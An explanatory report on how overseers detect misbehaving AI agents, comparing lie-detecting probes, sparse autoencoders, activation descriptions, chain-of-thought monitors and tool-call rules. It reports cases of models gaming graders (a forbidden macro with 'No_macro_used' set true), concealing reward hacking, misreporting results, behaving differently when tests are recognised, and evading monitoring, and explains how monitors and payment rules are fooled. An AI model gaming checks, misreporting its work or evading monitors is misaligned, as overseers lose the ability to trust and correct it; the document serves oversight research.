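If the migration agent detects that forty rows are blank but reports that every record moved, the overseer needs only a reliable sign that the report is a lie, not a full explanation of the network. Researchers look for such signs in a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs, and in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. There is far too much of either for a person to read, so each monitor reduces it to something simpler.

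| Monitor | What the overseer gets | Where the overseer's concept enters | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for lying | The labels on the training examples | The score follows something else that differed between the examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features with names | The names | No feature matches lying, or a name fits only some of the cases |
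| Activation description | A text | The question, or the reading of the text | The describing model guesses |
| Reader of written reasoning | A verdict on the reasoning | The reader's instructions | The reasoning leaves out what drove the answer |

These monitors can reveal what a check of the output would miss. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. It wrote nothing about a grader, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool for describing activations produced text about misleading a grader.

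### What a linear probe learns from its labels

A common probe, as *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes it, computes

P(lie) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit examples that people have labeled honest or deceptive. A simpler version skips this training and sets w to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

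Even a crude probe can work well. In 2024, Anthropic studied a model trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Researchers built a probe from the difference in the model's activations between "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?" It separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts almost perfectly. In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Models know when they're reward hacking* that probes can detect, in real time, an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking.

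A probe trained to separate two sets of labeled examples can track anything that consistently differs between them. Suppose researchers tell a model to be honest in half of the examples and to lie in the other half. The lie, the instruction to lie and the act of obeying an odd instruction then always occur together, so the probe can fit the labels by tracking any of them. If the lies are all about cities and the honest answers are not, it can also track the topic.

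von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Some answers came from the ordinary assistant and others from a model playing a character such as a flat-earther. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it suited the character. They then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave the label away. In another test, the model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but obeys it.

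The scores below are AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer as more honest than a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means the ranking is backwards.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Only the false answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
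| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The third probe looked robust until the last test, where it rated nearly every wrong answer that followed instructions as more honest than the right answer that disobeyed them. The fourth uses much the same method as Anthropic's successful probe from 2024, so a probe's success on one kind of deception is weak evidence that it will work on another.

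The last row shows von Klinski's own probe. Its training examples included cases in which telling the truth meant disobeying, so its perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising. Its 0.976 on characters absent from its training examples is better evidence. Other false cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for known false cues, yet scored 0.171 when the answers shared a character prompt. All of these tests used short exchanges, not long agent runs.

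Building a single probe to detect every kind of deception may also be the wrong goal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the choice of training data or layer. Choosing one probe for every kind of deception raised the score by 0.032, compared with 0.108 for choosing the best probe for each kind, although the probes behind the larger figure were chosen after seeing the results.

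### Features without the right name

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It converts an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each feature in an autoencoder has its own direction, d, in activation space. An autoencoder for the model Qwen3-8B in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) had 65,536 features. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names it. A feature whose strongest examples are spy stories might be named "deception", even though it stays inactive when an agent misreports a test result.

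There may also be no suitable feature. Researchers measure how much of the activation an autoencoder captures by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses the term "dark matter" for structure in an autoencoder's error that may come from features it never learned. An autoencoder can have a high fraction of variance explained (FVE) and still miss the one concept an overseer cares about. If the signs of lying make up 0.1% of the variance, it can explain the other 99.9% and leave out all of them. *Size Doesn't Matter* shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features. Among autoencoders whose explained variance differed by at most 0.4%, the best single feature identified a concept with 66.7% accuracy in the standard type and about 81% in a variant.

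When an overseer has labels, a simple probe is a strong alternative to a sparse autoencoder. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) used a linear probe on a model trained on neutrino detector data to predict errors in the estimated direction of particles, with an AUROC of 0.925. No single autoencoder feature passed the paper's tests for the same property. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes 2025 experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues in which an apparent advantage for autoencoders shrank once the probes could also combine activations from the whole text.

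Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that autoencoders, which should be more useful when the overseer doesn't know what to look for, can also miss a model's hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this. Its training data included an invented academic paper listing 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Autoencoder features pointed to separate habits, such as adding chocolate, but not to the idea that connected them, and they did not reliably help an auditing agent discover the motive. The autoencoder had learned from general text without the invented paper. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the paper, but developers can use that approach only if they already have the incriminating data.

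### Activations described in words

Agents with access to activation descriptions did discover the motive. The descriptions came from a *natural language autoencoder*, which represents an activation as a paragraph of text instead of a list of features. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description. Another receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both copies for keeping the reconstruction error small. The method reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8, so the activations rebuilt from the descriptions missed 20–40% of the variance.

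This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues found that descriptions made false claims about the model's input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that did not appear in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighboring positions were more likely to be true. Researchers checked these claims against the input, but as with activation oracles, they usually can't check a claim that the model is hiding something.

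An arithmetic test shows that the word "deception" can be hard to interpret. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer. A separate analysis indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied mainly on that result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

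Activation oracles take a question as well as an activation, so the overseer's concepts are part of the input, and the question can suggest an answer. Simple rewording shifted the scores of Fraser-Taliente's oracles by as much as 10%. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four oracles to recover a secret word trained into a model. The oracles' stated confidence gave no useful signal. Scoring each candidate word worked best, but this requires a list of possible answers, which an overseer who lacks the relevant concept can't provide.

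An activation oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether such descriptions contain any information from the inspected model, since they may contain only what the describing model could have supplied itself.

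### What written reasoning leaves out

The chain of thought is already in words, so another language model can read it for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that the opportunity may be fragile. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face. The monitor wasn't running at the time, so this is the company's untested estimate.

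*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) calls written reasoning *faithful* if it accurately reflects the computation behind the answer and *monitorable* if a reader can detect misbehavior from it. Suppose the migration agent writes "I'll say everything moved" after its network has already determined that report. The sentence did not affect the decision, but it would still alert the overseer.

To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Developers who tested only harmful hints would badly overestimate how much the reasoning discloses.

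In a simpler test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. When the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in descriptions of the model's activations. The researchers edited those descriptions to call the reward a penalty, converted the edit into a change in the activations, and got more odd numbers. This is better evidence than a description alone because it shows that what the text described affected the answer. However, the behavior was sensitive to the exact prompt.

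*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several causes of unfaithful reasoning. The written reasoning may justify an answer the model has already reached, help the model compute an answer without describing the computation, or contain encoded information. No leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

A model may also not need to write down its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models can solve without writing out steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. The institute's paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many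 of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes some of what monitors miss to ordinary progress. Better text prediction in base models and some architecture changes improve models' ability to reason without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can make models better at controlling what they write. Other research studies models that deliberately evade monitors.

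A monitor may raise fewer alarms because an agent's written reasoning has become less informative, even if its behavior hasn't improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the decline could be due to this omission rather than better behavior.

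### Models that recognize a test

Developers measure most monitors on staged examples, and those measurements may not apply to real use if the model can tell the two apart, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models distinguished them with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. However, the scores also depended, misleadingly, on who wrote the text. Every judge rated text written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

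Models often don't mention that they have recognized a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activation descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description treated the situation as a test. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a rate of 26% on a version of SWE-bench and under 1% in ordinary user conversations. But on a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the written reasoning showed more awareness than the descriptions, because the 50 sampled points often missed the relevant passage.

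Whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior depends on the model and the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. But when peralice added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53% (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). That experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment.

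Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model internally treated 43% of audit transcripts as tests in a way that shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card gives little indication of how the model's behavior changed. A change log for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

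Evaluation awareness could give a lie detector another false cue. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with AUROCs above 0.7. If the deceptive training examples look more like tests than the honest ones do, a probe trained to detect lies can learn to detect tests instead.

### False alarms over a million actions

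Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 10 of which are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones would produce 9 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. Checking all the alarms at a minute each would take about 167 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.0009%.

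A high AUROC doesn't avoid this problem. If von Klinski's probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on these actions, the average harmful action would still rank below about 24,000 harmless ones.

Combining monitors helps a great deal if their errors are independent. Suppose each has the rates above and the overseer acts only when all of them raise an alarm:

| Number of monitors | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
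|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 100 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1 |

If the overseer instead acts on an alarm from any of the three, they catch nearly all 10 harmful actions but also get almost 30,000 false alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, then uses a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and a human response.

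Combining monitors helps less when they make the same mistakes. If two monitors both react to harmless discussions of computer security, and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms remain instead of 100. Developers can easily measure this overlap because harmless actions are plentiful. Measuring how often monitors miss the same harmful action is much harder, because a million real actions include only ten harmful ones and a model may recognize staged ones as tests.

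## Which hardware verification methods carry over to AI agents?

Hardware verification methods carry over best to behavior that passes through a recorded interface. An agent's sequence of tool calls, each with a name, arguments and a result, is the nearest equivalent to a circuit's registers, memory and output signals. A program can check these calls against a rule, but it can't easily check the meaning of the agent's free text.

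### Rules over tool calls

A refinement map specifies which values to compare and when. Rule languages for agents specify some of this. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a payment might trigger a rule that asks the user to confirm if the amount is above a limit. *AgentLTL* (2026) adds rules about the order of calls, and uses the same language to check recorded runs and to enforce rules during a run. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that if the calls so far obey the specification, any further call its system issues will keep the sequence compliant. Like a refinement proof, the proof covers one step at a time, and it holds however the model chooses its calls.

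In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) measured how well such rules work. Their system, ContrAgent, checks each proposed call before the tool runs. One rule allows a refund only after an approval and only up to $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call and shows the agent which rule the call broke. The researchers tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks whose written procedures permit some requests and forbid others.

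| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The benchmark supplied explicit procedures that could be turned into rules, but most tasks lack such procedures. On another benchmark, the researchers could write rules only for policies that depended on tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They had to leave out policies that depended on facts in the database.

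A rule can also be checked only if the events it mentions are recorded. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) presents five general rules that require approval before risky actions such as deletions and payments. It applies them to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other text that the agent reads. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action they detected. Better recording would not have fixed this, because the user sends only one message, at the start, and has no chance to approve anything.

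A more specific rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the account data. On the banking tasks, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0% of successful attacks. An attacker can also write text that ends up in the agent's history. When the researchers added one line formatted like account data, the rule accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this, without reducing detection, by changing the rule to accept a recipient only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had made. Chip designers rarely face this problem, because a refinement map specifies a particular register and data can't be mistaken for a register.

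The map can also contain ordinary mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues at first identified approvals by searching for words such as "ack", which also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools.

### A reference learned from past runs

If nobody has written rules, developers can try to derive them from earlier behavior. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of tool calls to split normal runs into short sequences, and a language model summarizes the conditions under which each sequence occurs. In a simulated clinic, for example, knee or arm pain leads to an orthopedic referral. A new run passes if its sequences have occurred before and their conditions hold.

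Using DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 289 of 300 abnormal clinic runs, and its reported precision implies about 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs. Without the learned rules, DeepSeek-V3 caught 233 of the abnormal runs. In a security exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 anomalies planted in the agent's sequence of actions.

A reference built from past runs describes what agents have done, which may differ from what they should do. If every past migration had blanked malformed records, TraceAegis would treat blanking them as normal. It could also raise a false alarm when an agent finds a better way to do a task. Both test settings had fairly fixed workflows, and the company's agent always worked through the same five stages. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that current agents are distinctive because they devise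 a course of action as they run, without a complete model of the task. The more an agent does this, the less an overseer can infer about its next run from its past ones.

### Planted faults

Developers can test monitors by planting faults, as the Vortex engineers did with their checkers. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low in severity.

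A replay covers only misbehavior that someone has already found. Developers could get a wider range by training a model to misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model trained on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model attacked systems outside its test environment and tried to get around safety monitoring, although nobody had scripted those actions. Anthropic used it to study how cheating affects behavior, but a similar model could supply faults for testing monitors.

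Agents may also recognize a staged situation and behave differently, whereas a circuit with a flipped bit can't tell that an engineer flipped it.

### A verdict of "cannot tell"

Hardware verification has a third verdict, besides pass and fail, for results that can't be determined. Examples are the simulator's X and the runs that the Vortex engineers called "unverifiable". ContrAgent's third verdict means instead that the outcome is still open. If a rule requires a confirmation after every refund, the verdict stays open after a refund until the agent sends the confirmation, and becomes a failure if the session ends first. This verdict doesn't help when the record lacks the information that a rule needs.

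Kekatos and colleagues put rules about approvals and timing in a separate "unevaluable" category for 1,545 banking runs, because the recordings contained neither approvals nor timestamps. A monitor that assumed compliance whenever it found no evidence of a violation might have passed every run.

This method applies to agents without new theory, but someone has to act on the verdict. An engineer can investigate an unverifiable test the next day, while an agent in the middle of a task has to wait or continue unchecked. On open-ended tasks, a well-calibrated monitor might return "cannot tell" most of the time. Developers could still track unverified claims the way a hardware simulator tracks an X, or unknown value, through a circuit. If an agent's report depends on a sub-agent's unverified claim, the report should count as unverified too.

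### Assumptions that someone checks

Engineers check an RTL simulation's timing assumptions in a separate analysis. ContrAgent similarly separates what the agent must do from what its environment must provide. If a rule depends on a policy service to supply valid authorizations and the service fails, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. It can do this only for assumptions that someone has written down and that the recorded events can show to be false.

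The prompts in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Nobody had adequately checked this, and the machines were actually online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests. Neither company noticed it until a review in July 2026. In September, Anthropic reported another case from January, so the error had gone undetected for at least six months.

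The false assumption also affected later checks. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of the incidents, its live monitors reliably caught the behavior. Monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed one incident, because the model's reasoning led them to share its false assumption that its surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable. Prompts should give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access, because an instruction still applies if the designers were wrong about the environment.

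Trying to reach an outside website from the test machines could have exposed this error. Knowing which assumptions to test is harder, because an agent's surroundings have no equivalent of a circuit's timing formula, which lists the delays that matter.

### Restricting the agent so that a simple model holds

The clock makes circuits easier to describe because designers build them to follow its timing. Developers could similarly restrict an agent until a simple description of its actions is accurate. Foster notes that available actions, interfaces, permissions and computing power limit even an agent that devises its own plans.

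In the migration example, the company could give the agent only two tools instead of general access to the database. One copies a record and rejects any invalid date. The other sends a record to a person for review. Neither can write a blank row. The agent would then have to send the forty malformed records for review or leave them out, and the company could detect omissions by checking that every customer number appears in either the copied records or the records sent for review. The overseer would not need to predict how the agent reasons.

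Xiao and colleagues compared the cost of several restrictions on AgentDojo. They used recorded runs and published results for the model GPT-4o.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% |
| Offer only the tools the task needs | 6.8% | 71.8% |
| Block actions on untrusted targets (ContrAgent) | 11.1% | 71.8% |
| Use a classifier to detect hidden instructions | 8.0% | 41.9% |

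Restricting the tools stopped most attacks and reduced ordinary performance by less than one percentage point. AgentDojo's users state the whole task at the start, so the reduction would probably be larger on tasks where the agent discovers what it needs along the way. ContrAgent's rules also used the benchmark's information about which targets were legitimate.

Restrictions on tools don't cover everything an agent can do with words. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed across 22 models, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some only changed what the agent told the user. Even a well-defined tool may leave a similar gap. For example, an email tool can restrict the recipient but accept any text in the message field.

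Circuits have another advantage, because each gate removes small errors from the signal it receives. A tool that rejects invalid dates does something similar for a record's format, but it can't restore the record's meaning. If an agent copies a valid but wrong date, every later step will rely on that date.

### Training for outputs that a weaker reader can check

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, using correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers alternated between training the two models for several rounds.

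As training progressed, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder for people to evaluate. But the model trained to be checkable was less accurate, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

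Kim and Lee nearly eliminated this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. They caution that the older method may have done badly partly because its model had no chance to reason before writing a solution. They also ran no tests with people, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting helped human readers.

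Both methods used training problems with known answers. A checkable solution also may not show how the model reached its answer, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. This is a bigger problem for agents than in mathematics, where a valid solution is enough, because an agent's plan may have effects that its explanation leaves out.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts:

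- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the migration, the world model would describe both databases, and the specification would forbid any loss of customer data. The verifier could check the agent's plan before it ran. This would not require understanding the agent's network, because the plan is what affects the records.

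The main objection is that a proof about a world model may not apply to the world. In Anthropic's tests, a world model that included no internet connection could have supported a valid proof that no outside system was at risk. Ecker and colleagues point out that engineers validate their models against observations or more precise models, and can't prove them absolutely correct. A world model can allow for uncertainty, and a monitor could stop the system when events contradict the model, but both measures depend on someone anticipating what might be wrong.

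Writing the specification is also difficult, because misleading a customer lacks the fairly clear definition that losing a record has. A proof may also take too long to complete, as it did for the SHA-512 circuit. Better automated provers would shorten proofs but wouldn't fix an inaccurate world model or a poor specification. The proposal is therefore most plausible for narrow tasks in environments that engineers understand well.

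### Acting while a gap remains

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) proposes a way to use imperfect overseers without first closing the gap. At each step, the system compares possible actions with a cautious baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

U(a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

U is the agent's own score for an action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and λ sets how much weight the overseers get. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ, which here is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise. It then adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the harm rate the developers will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment.

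With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. So 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful action, which is a harm rate of 1 in 20. Under the method's assumptions, the long-run rate of harm can't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The researchers tested this on 300 software repairs. An agent wrote three patches for each repair, and for the most thorough patch, it had a 50% chance of being told to hide a security flaw. A weaker model reviewed each patch in ten calls.

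| Method | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the least thorough patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets but greatly reduced capability. With a target of 5%, it solved seven more problems than the cautious baseline and accepted 15 flawed patches.

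The method also relies on learning afterward whether each action was harmful, which an abstraction gap may prevent. If the company discovered only half of the flawed patches, the system could hold the observed rate at 5% while the true rate was 10%. If every overseer gave a harmful action the same score as the baseline, raising λ would not discourage it. The researchers say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls an average.

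### Differences that hardware only partly shares

Agents' tasks usually lack complete specifications. For example, the person who requests a data migration may learn of malformed dates only after the agent has dealt with them. Hardware specifications have gaps too, but designers leave out some details, such as timing, on purpose and can check them separately.

A learned agent's internal states were also never designed to match a reference. Hardware engineers can often avoid matching internal states by comparing only external behavior. Rules over tool calls carry over relatively well because they also check only external behavior. When engineers do need to map internal states to a reference, they can consult the design or change it, but neither option exists for a network whose concepts came from training.

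An agent's environment is more open than a circuit's. Circuit designers deal with heat, electrical interference and sometimes attackers by specifying legal inputs and adding safety margins. Voltage has a measurable safe range, but text has no similar range, and the line that defeated the payment rule had ordinary wording and appeared in an ordinary place.

Finally, training can adapt an agent to its checker. Ecker and colleagues warn of a related problem in chip design, where optimizing a visible measure such as speed can worsen something the design model leaves out. However, a finished circuit doesn't change in response to its tests. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty.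 A monitor that passed its planted-fault tests before such training might fail them afterward, so developers would have to repeat the tests as the agent changes and keep some checks out of the training reward.
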